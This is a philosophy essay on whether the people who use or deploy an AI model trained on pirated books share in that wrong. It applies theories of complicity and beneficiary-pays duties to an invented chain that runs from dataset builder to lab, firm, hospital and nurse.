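Some philosophers think that all complicity ultimately depends on causal contribution. In earlier work on the ethics of war, Bazargan-Forward described a lookout who falls asleep during a bank robbery. The robbers kill two witnesses, and would have gone ahead without her. She seems partly liable for the deaths although she contributed nothing. One reply is that people who judge her liable are assuming that she did contribute, since the robbers probably went in with more confidence because they thought someone was keeping watch. If everyone knew in advance that she would sleep through the robbery, and nobody took any encouragement from her presence, she would seem no more involved than if she were asleep at home, apart from her failure to warn the police.

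This is a good objection to the idea that merely wanting to belong to a group makes someone complicit. It is less effective against Kutz, because the altered case removes more than the lookout's influence. If everyone knows that she will be asleep, she has no part to play, so she cannot intend to play one. Kutz could agree that she is not complicit. Dresden is also different, because the crews did drop bombs on the city, even if one aircraft fewer would not have changed the total. The dispute matters little for the nurse, who neither intended to take part in the copying nor had any effect on it.

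Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), has a different worry about intentions, which is that people describe their own conduct in flattering terms, particularly when things go badly. Kutz thinks that Miriam could not sustain the belief that she only works in the lab. Pauer-Studer answers that some people deceive themselves without difficulty, so we cannot rely on their discomfort.

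She looks instead at what a professional role requires. A basketball player may break a rule now and then, but he can't reject the rules altogether and still be a basketball player. Some roles also depend on an aim, as a judge's role depends on justice. If someone claims such a role while working for an institution that makes the role's aim impossible, their account of themselves is incoherent and cannot clear them of complicity.

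Pauer-Studer's example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the special courts of the SS. He prosecuted camp officers for corruption and unauthorised killings, at some risk to himself, and obtained a warrant for Adolf Eichmann's arrest in a case involving diamonds. He did not intend to take part in the crimes he investigated and saw himself as a judge upholding the law. But the SS courts answered to Heinrich Himmler, who had ordered the worst of the crimes, and they could not aim at justice in any ordinary sense.

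Nothing in the chain is nearly as grave, but the lab might employ someone in a similar position, such as an executive whose job is to protect authors' interests and who stays in that job while the lab trains on pirated books. She may be sincere when she says she respects authors, but on this account that would not clear her. The hospital does not have this problem, because its purpose is to care for patients, and it can do that with a model trained on stolen novels.

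The test's weakness is that it depends on what people claim about themselves. If Morgen had admitted that he served a criminal organisation for the salary, his account of himself would have been coherent, but he would have been no less complicit. Pauer-Studer calls her approach an indirect way of establishing complicity. It works well for rejecting an excuse, but it does not explain why the person needed one.

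### If authors and users create the output together

A user might also share in the wrong through what the model produces. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, argue that a collective creates each AI image or text, and that it may include the user, the AI system and the people whose work the developers trained it on. The strength of each member's claim as a creator depends on factors such as whether the output would have been different without them, how much control they had, how original their contribution was and how directly it shaped the result.

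An artist who starts from her own sketch and steers the system through many versions has a strong claim to be a co-creator of the picture, while someone who types "cat on a mat" and accepts the first result has a weak one. People whose work went into the training data affect any particular output only indirectly, and someone who once posted 27 ordinary photographs of his cat makes no recognisable difference to it. Jamal, an imagined digital artist who spent years developing a distinctive style, has a better claim. His influence is also indirect, but the system could not produce new pictures in his style without his work, and the look of his pictures helps to determine how the new ones look. Khosrowi and colleagues therefore think it plausible to count him as a distant co-creator of a picture someone requests in that style.

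Their argument is about credit and would be a poor basis for a charge of complicity. If belonging to the collective made someone a party to the taking, Jamal would be complicit in the taking of his own pictures. The developers mostly fall outside the collective, because they build the system without making any particular image. A group that can include the victim and leave out the people who took his work is not the group that did the taking. The nurse who supplies the facts and corrects the draft may well be the main creator of her handover notes, but that has no bearing on how the lab got its books.

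The argument does point to a wrong that users might commit themselves. Khosrowi and colleagues say that Jamal may reasonably refuse to be a co-creator with people whose values he may not share. A user who knows he has refused and still asks for pictures in his style is disregarding his wishes herself, so if that is wrong, she is a principal rather than an accomplice.

*We Are All Creators* (2025) takes the idea of shared creation in the opposite direction. It describes training data as a crystallised form of collective human knowledge, and argues that this complicates talk of theft because nobody can trace an output to particular sources. Being unable to trace outputs makes it hard to pay authors for each one, but it doesn't answer a complaint about piracy, since the builder copied 100,000 particular books and could presumably list them.

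### Acting as though the taking were permissible

People can also seem complicit because of what they appear to approve. *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity* (Donohue, 2021) begins with a student who tells her roommate that she plans to cheat in an exam. The roommate hopes she won't, but nods along and doesn't object. The student cheats, as she would have done anyway. The roommate did not cause the cheating or intend to take part in it, but Donohue thinks that she is complicit.

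On Donohue's *deliberative* account, this is because the roommate failed in a duty concerning how someone else decides what to do. We have a duty, for example, to take reasonable care that our conduct does not give other people false beliefs or confirm the ones they have. Someone who fails in such a duty with regard to a wrong becomes complicit if the other person then commits that wrong. In the dissertation, Donohue presents this as one way of being complicit and allows that there may be others. *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, a paper drawn from the dissertation, makes the stronger claim that all complicity is of this kind.

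The bolder claim has to explain the driver of a getaway car, who seems to be complicit because she drives and not because of anything she says. Donohue's explanation has four steps:

1. The driver has to decide whether to drive.
2. Driving would help the robber, so whether the robbery is permissible bears on her decision.
3. By driving, she acts as though the robbery were permissible, whatever she privately thinks.
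4. She therefore expresses a false moral view, and fails in her duty of care towards other people's beliefs.

A driver who could not have known about the robbery expresses no attitude toward it by driving, but a driver who deliberately avoided asking so that she could later deny knowing is treated as if she had known.

The explanation is ingenious, but the message sent by driving a getaway car does not seem to be the main thing wrong with it. A driver who condemns robbery throughout the journey has probably misled nobody, and she is still an accomplice. Donohue agrees that this driver seems complicit, but says that opinions differ and takes the disagreement as a sign that it is equally unclear whether she failed in her duty. The dissertation's more modest claim is easier to accept.

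In the nurse's case, the argument fails at the second step because her use of a finished model doesn't help the builder. She therefore doesn't have to settle whether the copying was permissible before deciding whether to use the model. Donohue also holds that a person becomes complicit only if the wrong follows her failure, and it is too late for anyone to talk the builder out of the copying. Someone who says that the authors deserved it may be callous, but on this account she is not complicit in what has already happened to them.

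The lab still has to decide what to train its next model on. Donohue thinks that people can have a duty to object even when they expect to be ignored, and that who has the duty depends on their position. A board member who knows about his company's wrongdoing has it because of his seat on the board. The firm's position is similar. It deals with the lab directly, has read about the pirated books and has never raised the subject. If it renews its contract without objecting and the lab uses the pirate library again, the firm's silence will look a lot like the board member's. The hospital could object through the firm. The nurse has no dealings with the lab and little power at work. Donohue finds it hard to say even whether a graduate student must speak out against harassment in her own department, so it would be harsh to demand more of the nurse.

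What an action expresses is also less clear when people disagree about whether the conduct it is connected to is wrong. Donohue gives the example of driving a friend to collect a lunch that contains meat. Even if eating meat is wrong, the drive may express no view about it. Likewise, a hospital that deploys a model trained on scraped web pages expresses little about scraping. It expresses more about piracy if it announces a partnership with a lab that everyone knows used a pirate library, because few people defend piracy.

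### Whether disclosure is endorsement

Jonathan Chan, an academic programmer, argues in *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026) that being open about using a model makes the appearance of approval worse. Chan thinks it would be deceptive to present generated work to other people without saying so. But "disclosure itself signals endorsement", and nobody can attach an essay on their personal philosophy to every disclosure. When one colleague after another mentions using a model, together they suggest that everyone else should try it, whatever reservations each of them has. Chan would therefore refuse even a model trained on data that people had agreed to provide, because those who followed the example might choose a worse one.

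The claim about disclosure is doubtful. When medical researchers declare that a drug company paid for their trial, readers take this as a statement of fact, not as a recommendation to accept money from drug companies. If anything signals approval, it is the use of the models, and hiding that use would remove the signal only by deceiving people. Chan's argument is therefore an argument against using the models, which is how Chan treats it.

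A short statement can also correct a false impression. Donohue suggests that words can settle what an ambiguous action means, although they can do little to change the meaning of a clear one. The hospital could print on its leaflets, "We used AI to draft this, and have asked our supplier where the training data came from." Nobody would read that as approval of pirate libraries. The statement would have to be true, and the hospital would eventually have to do more than repeat it. Donohue thinks that taking back a view one has expressed often requires action as well as words, so a hospital that prints the same sentence every year and renews the same contract will eventually convince nobody. Similar worries about endorsement arise when scientists cite data from Nazi experiments.

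Chan's point about the combined effect of many users is stronger. If twenty colleagues each admit, with some embarrassment, that a model saved them an afternoon, the twenty-first will still be curious. But they convey only that the model is useful, which may well be true. They would fail in the duty Donohue describes only if they encouraged a false belief, for instance that the lab was entitled to the books. If their influence matters anyway, it is because it brings in new customers, and that matters only if new customers lead to more copying.

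Refusing even ethically trained models goes too far. Someone who eats a bean burger in public may make burgers look appealing, but she is not complicit when the man at the next table orders beef. A duty of reasonable care covers mistakes that other people are likely to make because of what we do. A hospital that chooses a licensed model and explains why makes it harder for anyone to think that the source of the data doesn't matter.

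## Complicity as causal contribution

On a causal view of complicity, people share in a wrong only if they help cause it. The nurse is therefore not complicit in the original copying, which was over before she opened the chatbot. The firm and the hospital may still be complicit in any later copying, since their money could help pay for it.

Gardner defends a view of this kind in *Complicity and causality*. He argues that principals and accomplices both change what happens, but accomplices do so through principals. If I pay a hitman to kill my enemy, the death is a consequence of my payment. But only the hitman is the killer, because contributing to someone else's killing is different from killing. A father who goes away for a month and leaves his toddler locked in the house without food kills her himself. If he fails to stop someone else from poisoning her, he is at most an accomplice.

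A hitman is not excused because he was paid, and his freedom to refuse the money does not excuse the person who hired him. Blomberg also accepts that someone who gets another person to commit a murder may not count as a killer, but thinks that this does not settle how responsible he is for the death. So a customer whose money helped the lab copy books is not excused because the lab could have licensed them.

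### Help that nobody needed

Help makes someone an accomplice only if it has some effect. If I send a burglar a crowbar and it never arrives, I have only tried to help him. It is harder to say whether I am an accomplice if he uses my crowbar but would have got in without it, because my help did not change the number of burglaries.

Gardner compares this to the arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. The dealer has to justify his own sales, and his competitors would have had to justify theirs. He could cite the sales he prevented only if he had entered the trade to prevent them, but he entered it for the money. A firm that says a competitor would have used the lab's model anyway is making the same bad excuse. But the firm needs an excuse only if using the model contributes to a wrong, and that is much less obvious for fine-tuning a model on nursing manuals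 than for selling weapons.

In *Against Accomplice Liability*, Kaiserman (2021) discusses an American case in which four brothers rode to the next town to kill a man, and someone stopped a telegram that would have warned him. The prosecution could not show that the telegram would have saved him. The court still convicted the person who stopped it, because depriving the victim of "a single chance of life" was enough.

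Kutz concluded from the bombing of Dresden that causation can't be what makes people accountable, since no crewman made a difference to the total damage. Defenders of a causal condition reply that a person can cause something that would have happened anyway. If three people stab a man to death, for example, it would be absurd to say that none of the wounds helped to cause his death. Perhaps an effect need not depend on each of its causes, or perhaps a cause need only affect exactly how and when something happens. Either way, the crewman was a cause, since without his bombs the city would have burned slightly differently.

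That second test is very easy to pass. Even a mother whose letter was in one pilot's pocket very slightly affected exactly how the raid went. But causal involvement is only a necessary condition for responsibility, which also depends on what people knew and intended.

Some harms are hard to assign to anyone without a causal test. The cod stock off Newfoundland collapsed after years of overfishing. One trawler fewer would not have saved it, and the crews probably didn't see themselves as part of a shared project. If people were responsible only for what they could have prevented or what they planned together, nobody would be responsible for the collapse, even though the trawler crews, unlike everyone else, took the fish.

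Intention without any effect also seems insufficient for complicity. In a television comedy sketch, the mother of a blind young neo-Nazi secretly replaces his swastika badges with harmless ones. Suppose he joins a march that stirs up violence, and the sight of him calms things down a little. He deserves blame for what he was trying to do, but it would be odd to hold him responsible for violence that he reduced.

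How much the other contributors knew may also matter. In an example from *Being implicated*, Adam tips a solvent into a lake, knowing it is toxic. Many others do the same after a normally reliable source has told them it is safe, and together they pour in enough to kill the fish many times over. Adam's share would have been harmless by itself. It seems fitting to be indignant at him for his recklessness, but not for the dead fish. If all the others had been reckless too, it would seem fitting to be indignant at him for the fish as well. So the firm may have more to answer for if the lab's other customers have also read the press reports and kept paying.

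### Buying from a thief

Even a generous causal test requires the cause to come before the effect. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in a summary of *On complicity and compromise*, say that complicity requires a contribution that is at least potentially causal, and that pardoning a wrong wholly in the past may contribute nothing to it. A hospital that signs its first contract after the lab has trained the model seems to be in the same position, because it can't have caused copying that took place two years earlier.

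But the same reasoning seems to excuse people who buy stolen goods. Suppose a burglar steals a violin and later sells it to a dealer who knows it is stolen. The dealer did not cause the burglary, but hardly anyone would call him innocent. English law makes handling stolen goods a separate offence, with twice the maximum sentence for theft. Gardner, too, distinguishes complicity in a wrong from what people do with the wrong afterwards. He says that companies that profit from cheap infrastructure built by slaves may be compounding the wrong, but that calling this complicity can be misleading.

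The dealer wrongs the violinist partly by keeping her violin from her, which continues what the burglar began. This explanation doesn't apply easily to books, because their authors still have them. It works better for the voice actor, whose voice the speech model can still imitate. It could also apply to a hospital that downloads a model containing most of a novel and runs it on its own computers. That hospital may itself be keeping a copy of the novel, which would make it a principal. A hospital that uses the model over the internet keeps no copy, and models may not contain copies of most scraped text.

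The dealer's money also gives the burglar a reason to steal again. This makes the dealer complicit in later burglaries, but it gives the owner of the first violin no claim against the dealer. Similarly, if the hospital's payments help to fund more copying, the people it helps to wrong are the writers whose books are copied next. Any duty to the writers whose books were among the first 100,000 would need a different basis.

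Causal contribution is easier to show for people who buy sweatshop goods than for people who use AI models. A factory that sells more shirts has to make more, usually in the same conditions, but a lab doesn't have to copy another book each time someone takes out a subscription. In *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, Brock asks whether people who buy sweatshop goods are complicit in exposing workers to serious disease, and begins by applying Lepora and Goodin's account. Lawford-Smith prefers that account to Kutz's for assessing consumer complicity and argues that consumers are complicit in at least two of the ways it distinguishes.

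Finally, the burglar stole the violin on Monday because he expected to sell it. That expectation explains the burglary, and Friday's sale does not, because he would have had the same expectation if the dealer had died on Wednesday. But the dealer's earlier conduct might explain it. If everyone in town knows that he never asks questions, that reputation encouraged the burglary, and he is complicit in it. A first-time buyer who knows just as much about the violin is not complicit in that theft, though he may be just as bad a person.

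The lab, too, copied the books because it expected customers. A firm that had paid for the lab's earlier models without asking where the text came from helped to create that expectation. So if two hospitals signed identical contracts for the new model, and one had used the previous version in the same way while the other had never bought such a model, only the first would be complicit in the copying behind the new one. Its contribution would be very small, but the distinction seems right.

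The builder gave the dataset away, so a customer's money could not have encouraged that copying in the same way. On the causal view, the complicity of most parties near the end of the chain depends on what they contribute to the next round of copying.

### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in the book *On Complicity and Compromise*, offer a formula for how blameworthy an act of complicity is:

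blameworthiness = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

BF is the badness of the principal's wrong. RF is the accomplice's responsibility for her own act, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily and whether she knew, or could and should have found out, both that she was contributing to the principal's act and that the act was wrong. If any of these conditions fails completely, RF is zero and so is the result. CF is the size of her contribution, including how essential it was and how close it was to the wrong in the causal chain. SP is the extent to which she shared the principal's purpose.

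The formula allows an accomplice to be more blameworthy than a principal. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim has done the worse thing, but he acted under duress and Sam did not, so Sam is more to blame.

To apply the formula to the invented chain, suppose that the builder adds recent books to the dataset and the lab downloads the new version for its next model. The lab is the principal for the copies it makes. The builder, who was the principal in the original copying, is now also an accomplice in the lab's copying. The scores below are illustrative and run from 0 to 1. The badness of the lab's copying is 0.5.

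| Party | Responsibility (RF) | Contribution (CF) | Shared purpose (SP) | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Lab | – | – | – | Principal, so the formula does not apply |
| Firm | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Hospital | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Nurse | 0 | Almost 0 | 0 | 0 |

Other numbers would be just as defensible, but it would be hard to justify ranking the parties differently without changing the facts. The nurse scores zero because she had no realistic way to learn what was in the training data. If a colleague told her, her responsibility would rise, but her contribution would still be tiny. The hospital's responsibility depends on how much it could and should have found out.

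Shared purpose has a large effect on blameworthiness. Suppose the firm tells the lab that it wants a model that knows the latest books and that it doesn't care how the lab gets them. If that raises the firm's score for shared purpose from 0 to 0.2, its blameworthiness rises ninefold, from 0.015 to 0.135, even though its payments have not changed.

This effect may be too large. The second half of the formula leaves out badness, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless the score for shared purpose already allows for the difference. It also leaves out contribution, so someone who eagerly approves of a crime but does nothing to help would still get a positive score. Lepora and Goodin avoid this second result by requiring a contribution before anyone counts as complicit, so the formula can be used to compare accomplices but not to identify them.

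A positive score also doesn't mean that someone is to blame overall. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, give the example of a doctor at a fertility clinic whose board encourages the routine use of "add-ons", extra treatments with little evidence behind them. By offering them, the doctor knowingly contributes to the problem, so he has something to answer for. Whether he is to blame overall depends on how he responds. He could challenge the clinic's policy or at least raise his concerns, but a token response isn't enough. By this standard, the firm could considerably reduce its blame by asking the lab about its books and acting on the answer.

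### Kaiserman's case against accomplices

Kaiserman thinks the criminal law should stop convicting people as accomplices, partly because it treats trivial help like the crime itself. Courts have held one person guilty of theft for holding a thief's baby while he took cash from a till, and another guilty of making bootleg liquor for bringing the distiller his lunch. In an English survey, nearly 80% of people thought a murder charge inappropriate for those who help or encourage a killer.

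Another complaint is that an accomplice's guilt depends on the principal's. Suppose a woman hands a man a loaded gun and tells him it contains blanks. He fires it to frighten someone and kills that person. He did not intend to hurt anyone, so he did not commit murder, and the woman therefore can't be an accomplice to murder, even though she is more to blame than he is. Both complaints rest on a simpler one, that it is wrong to convict people of crimes they did not commit.

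Kaiserman would instead make it a crime to contribute to causing a harm. A gun trader who knowingly sells to a murderer would be guilty of contributing to a death, and her sentence would depend on how much she contributed. To count as a cause, an event must belong to a group of events that were together enough to produce the effect, and that would not have been enough without it. Its degree of contribution is then:

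P(effect given this cause) ÷ the sum of P(effect given each cause in the group)

Suppose a murderer buys a gun from a trader and learns from an informer where his victim is hiding. Guns are easy to get, but only the informer knows the hiding place. Suppose also that the chance of the murder is 90% given the tip and 10% given the gun. If we compare only these two, the informer's contribution is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If guns were scarce and the victim easy to find, the trader would have contributed more.

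This describes the firm well. If its money helped the lab to copy more books, it is about right to say that the firm contributed a little to the copying. It seems wrong to say that the firm copied the books itself.

The measure is less suited to a large market. Suppose the lab will copy more books if any two of its hundred customers renew their contracts, and each of them almost certainly will. Each renewal then counts as a cause. Given any one renewal, the copying is almost certain, because at least one other customer will almost certainly renew. The formula therefore assigns each renewal in any pair about half of the contribution, although the lab would still have copied the books without either of them. A customer deciding whether to renew needs to know how likely her decision is to change anything.

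### What one subscription can be expected to do

Shelly Kagan answered a similar question about meat in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011). Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases have no effect on his orders, but every 25th prompts him to order another batch. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of prompting an order for 25 more, so her expected effect is one more chicken ordered.

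Suppose similarly that every 100,000 subscriptions to the lab's model prompt one further taking of 100,000 books. A single subscription then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of prompting a taking, and its expected effect is

1/100,000 × 100,000 books = 1 book.

One subscription will almost certainly change nothing, but in the rare case where it does, it leads to the copying of 100,000 books. Its expected effect is therefore one book copied, or 500 dollars in fees that the lab avoids paying. If the hospital has 1,000 accounts, and each counts as one subscription, its expected effect is 1,000 books and 500,000 dollars in unpaid fees, which is more than the 200,000 dollars the model saves it.

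These estimates depend on the assumption that the lab copies in proportion to demand. If a 10% fall in subscriptions instead reduced copying by only 0.1%, each subscription would have a hundredth of the effect. The expected number of books would fall from 1 to 0.01, and the hospital's would fall to 10, worth 5,000 dollars. If copying did not respond to demand at all, both numbers would be zero.

Mark Budolfson has argued against Kagan that real supply chains often have enough slack to absorb one customer's choice. Shops throw food away and suppliers make rough forecasts, so a single purchase can be much less likely to matter than the average suggests. Kagan's argument fits books even less well than chickens, because a lab needs only one copy of a book to train a model that serves a million people. More customers might lead the lab to train its next model sooner, but they might also give it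 enough money to pay for licences, in which case a subscription could reduce piracy.

If Bowman is right that the industry runs on investors' money, subscriptions may have no such effect. He adds that most subscriptions appear to lose the companies money, so a boycott might even leave the companies better off. But investors accept losses now because they expect customers to pay later, and they would surely notice if everyone cancelled. Bowman's argument shows that the link between subscriptions and copying may be weak and indirect, but not that there is no link. He also thinks that using models uncritically gives the industry power even if subscribing does not, so the hospital's endorsement might matter more than its fee.

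Nobody outside the lab has a good estimate of how much its copying responds to demand. Suppose the hospital is 99% sure that its subscription makes no difference, and thinks there is a 1% chance that copying rises in full proportion to demand. The subscription's expected effect is again 10 books. So "it probably makes no difference" is a weaker defence than it sounds. It is a good reason to keep something valuable, but it hardly excuses the hospital from taking an hour to ask the supplier a question.

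In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), Julia Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about an outcome even if it has no chance of making a difference by itself, as long as it remains possible that too few people will do their part. If authors organise a campaign to make the lab buy licences, a hospital that joins while the outcome is open can help the campaign succeed, even if it would have done just as well without that hospital. Once the lab has signed the licences, joining no longer helps. Nefsky's account explains boycotts better than the arithmetic does, but their value then depends on there being a campaign to join.

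### Whether the case for universities covers scraping

de Fine Licht brings many of these considerations together in asking whether a university should ban or heavily restrict its students' use of generative AI. More than 27% of leading American research universities already discourage it. He concludes that worries about labour, energy and privacy don't give a single university a strong reason for heavy restrictions, and he extends this to scraping without working through the case.

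His main point about causation is that companies would build the models anyway. They make general models for everyone, so one university's decision has practically no effect on how they treat their workers or how often they train. He considers Derek Parfit's argument that tiny contributions to a great harm still count, and John Broome's that raising the probability of harm can be wrong. He replies that one university's effect is practically zero on either view. A famous university might influence others by its example, but he doubts that a less prestigious one would.

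This carries over quite well to scraping, because a lab that has copied a book does not need to copy it again for each new university. But the calculation for the hospital applies here too, because a university may have 30,000 students and a small chance of prompting a very large taking is not the same as no chance.

He also argues that exploitation is not essential to AI, because companies can adopt fair labour standards. A company could raise its workers' wages next month, and a university that kept using its models would then be supporting better conditions. If a lab bought licences next month, that would do less for the authors already affected. Its existing model would still be one trained on pirated books until the lab replaced it.

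De Fine Licht's argument about distance applies least well to wrongfully obtained data. Developers increasingly build academic tools on open models such as DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama. Even if companies made those models in bad conditions, he says, the tools are further removed from the wrong, and on some theories of complicity this reduces the moral taint. That seems plausible for labour, since nothing in a model's weights harms the people who labelled its data, but the weights can contain the books the model was trained on. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, memorized the first *Harry Potter* book. A university that downloads it to build its own tool may be closer to the copying than one that pays for a chatbot. Open models do have one advantage on the causal view, because a university can often use them without paying the developer and so does less to fund the next dataset.

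On privacy, de Fine Licht recommends that universities provide licensed tools that they have checked, partly because students may respond to a ban by secretly using worse ones. This protects the students' own data, but it doesn't help a novelist whose book the lab copied unless the university also checks where the training data came from.

He thinks a strict rule against taking part in a wrong would forbid too much, even if taking part is objectionable when it makes no difference. Mining the minerals in computers also involves exploitation and environmental damage, so the rule would require universities to give up computers. Since universities could barely function without them, he considers this consequence absurd and rejects the rule.

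This is a good argument against refusing everything with a wrong somewhere in its history, but it is much weaker against a rule of avoiding such things when there is a decent alternative at a reasonable price. No university can buy a computer whose supply chain involved no wrongdoing, but it may be able to buy a model trained on licensed text, or do without a model for some purposes. The rule would also require it to buy computers with better supply chains where it can, which is not an absurd requirement.

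He argues that one university has little influence, but several acting together might have a good deal, because AI companies want universities as customers and recruit their graduates. He thinks this position may give universities stricter duties than other institutions have to press for better practices.

That applies at least as well to data as to labour. Working conditions at a distant subcontractor are hard to check, but fifty universities buying jointly could refuse to sign without a list of the datasets and licences. They would also have a particular reason to ask for the list, because their own staff wrote some of the books.

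## Duties without blame: benefiting from injustice and sharing in an unjust system

Unlike Anna, who can return her second-hand bicycle, the hospital has nothing of the authors' to return unless it downloaded a model that contains the books. It has gained only a saving on paperwork. Many philosophers think it could still owe the authors something, simply because it benefited from what the lab did to them.

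They call this idea the *beneficiary pays principle*. Bazargan-Forward (2020), in *What do the Innocent Beneficiaries of Wrongdoing Owe?*, states it as a directed, enforceable duty to compensate the victim. Because the duty is directed, the hospital would owe the authors in particular and could not settle the debt by donating to a children's library. Because it is enforceable, others could make the hospital pay. The duty comes from the benefit alone, so it doesn't matter whether the hospital caused the wrong, wanted the benefit or was meant to have it.

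The law imposes a similar duty. *Developments in the Law* (2020), a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that damages for a tort such as negligence compensate for the victim's loss, while restitution for unjust enrichment depends on the defendant's gain, whether or not she was at fault. If someone pays 100 dollars into your account by mistake, you have to return it.

### Butt's argument from condemnation

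Butt (2007), in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, imagines four people who farm separate quarters of an island. Each needs 200 kilos of the island's only crop to survive. One works from dawn to dusk and grows 700. The others take things easy and grow exactly 200 each, until one of them secretly diverts the underground river to steal water from two of her neighbours. She makes a mistake, and all the water runs to one of those neighbours, who harvests 400 kilos without knowing why. The thief and the other neighbour harvest nothing. The thief kills herself, and the neighbour with no crop will starve unless somebody gives her 200 kilos.

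Although the hard worker could spare the food most easily, it seems wrong to ask her first when the lucky neighbour has a surplus that came from the victim's water. Butt concludes that gaining from an injustice, even by accident, can make someone responsible for helping the victim.

Butt thinks that beneficiaries can owe compensation even when the victim is in no danger, unlike on the island, where somebody has to help. He supports this with an example that Robert Fullinwider had used to argue the opposite. My neighbour pays a company to resurface his driveway, but an enemy of his swaps the instructions, and the workers resurface mine instead. The enemy then disappears. Fullinwider thinks I owe my neighbour nothing because I never asked for a new driveway.

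Butt agrees that I don't have to pay the full price of 500 pounds, since I might never have wanted the work at that price. But if I would happily have paid 200, I can give my neighbour up to 200 pounds without ending up worse off than if nobody had touched the driveway. That is the most I can owe, and I owe it only if the wrongdoer can't or won't pay.

Butt argues that people who condemn an injustice should want to undo its effects, including those that benefit them. Suppose an unknown enemy interferes with a will, so that Beth inherits the estate that Alice's parents had meant for Alice. Beth says she is sorry and wishes it had never happened, but she refuses to give up the estate. Butt writes, "The refusal undermines the condemnation." If she keeps refusing when nobody else will put things right, he thinks she stops being an innocent beneficiary and becomes a wrongdoer herself.

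Lindstad (2019), in *What is the Wrong in Retaining Benefits from Wrongdoing?*, objects that this argument doesn't apply specifically to beneficiaries. If a rich neighbour of Alice's also condemns what happened and could easily help her, his inaction casts as much doubt on his condemnation as Beth's does on hers. To single out Beth, Butt also needs to claim that condemning a past act commits us to making the present more like a world in which it never happened, and Lindstad sees no reason to accept that. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects, as summarised in Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*, that the argument would also apply to victims. It would imply that a novelist who tells the hospital to keep its money undermines her own condemnation of piracy, which is hard to believe.

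These objections to the argument are convincing, but they don't weaken the island example. Lindstad is inclined to share the intuition that beneficiaries owe something extra, and experiments suggest that many people do too. But an explanation of why beneficiaries would owe more is still missing.

### Whether the benefit itself matters

Two years before Butt's article, Anwander's *Contributing and Benefiting* (2005) challenged a similar claim by Thomas Pogge about world poverty. Pogge holds that people in rich countries have a duty not to contribute to unjust poverty and another not to profit from it. Anwander accepts the first duty but denies that profiting is a separate wrong for which people owe compensation. People who profit from an unjust system usually support it too, so it is easy to blame their profiting for the harm their support causes.

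A hospital that runs a free, openly available model would save the same 200,000 dollars without helping to fund more copying. If Anwander is right, this hospital doesn't wrong the authors merely by benefiting. It might still have a duty to help them, since Anwander allows that benefits might create such duties, but it would not be making amends.

Barry and Wiens (2014), in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, also deny that benefiting from a wrong is enough to create a duty to its victims. In one of their cases, a terrorist's bomb injures several people. Bill runs into a café to escape the blast and meets Susan, and they later build a very profitable business together. Bill and Susan have gained from the bombing, but it would be strange to make them pay the victims' medical bills.

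According to Barry and Wiens, an innocent beneficiary owes the victims something only if keeping the benefit sustains the harm. This happens when she holds property or money to which a victim has an unmet claim. Suppose Bill steals John's car and gives Susan his own old car, which he no longer needs. John never owned the car Susan now has, but its value came to her from what Bill gained by the theft. John therefore has a claim on it if Bill can't repay him, but Susan can keep it if Bill does.

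The authors have a claim of this kind against the lab for the unpaid licence fees. The firm and the hospital bought what they use, so at most they hold the part of the lab's saving that it passed on in lower prices.

Keeping a benefit can also sustain a harm when the benefit came through an unfair practice. Barry and Wiens describe a law firm that makes it harder for women to win promotion. No particular woman can show that a particular post should have been hers, but the men who were promoted still owe the women something, such as agreeing to compete again on fair terms. This holds even for a man who would have won anyway, which counts against a hospital's defence that a licensed model would have served it just as well. But the hospital's duty might be modest, such as agreeing to move to a licensed model when one is available.

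Lindstad thinks this account has the same fault as Butt's. The authors' claims remain unmet as long as nobody pays them, and a wealthy stranger who could pay helps to leave them unmet just as much as the hospital does. The objection is stronger against the law firm case than against the car case, because Susan has the car and the stranger doesn't. But a duty to return other people's property needs no special principle about benefits, since Susan would have to return the car even if she got no benefit from it.

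### Benefits that people choose to keep

The hospital signed its first contract with only a general suspicion about how AI companies get their data. Suppose a journalist then tells the manager exactly which pirate library the lab used, and the hospital renews. Avia Pasternak, in "Voluntary Benefits from Wrongdoing" (2014), argues that people who choose a benefit they could have avoided owe more than people who receive one unknowingly or under duress, because they have broken a duty not to take advantage of wrongs done to others. On this view, the hospital might owe the authors its gain and an additional amount for choosing to keep benefiting.

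Goodin and Pasternak (2016) argue in *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing* that even people who can't avoid a benefit may do wrong in how they approach it. A firm whose business plan depends on the lab never paying for books is in a morally worse position than one that would welcome a licensed model. Unterreiner suggests in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* that people who oppose the injustice they gain from may have to give up less, depending on how they intend to use the benefit. For example, if a writers' union used the lab's model to draft letters demanding payment from the lab, few people would think the union owed compensation for using it.

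The wrongdoer's intentions seem less important. Butt thinks that people should feel the duty most strongly if the wrongdoer meant them to benefit, because if they do nothing, the injustice achieves its aim. Barry and Wiens reply with the case of a man who stabbed the tennis player Monica Seles during a match in 1993 so that Steffi Graf could return to the top of the rankings. Graf didn't know him, and it seems implausible that she owed Seles more than the other players who gained from Seles's absence did. The lab likewise made its model for customers such as the firm, but that alone doesn't increase the firm's duty.

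### Knight's objection from luck

*Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck* (Knight 2013) offers a different explanation of the island case. The lucky neighbour's windfall and the victim's disaster were both matters of luck, since neither person did anything to bring them about. Luck egalitarians think that nobody should be worse off than others through luck of this kind, so they would also ask the lucky neighbour to help, for reasons that need not involve the theft.

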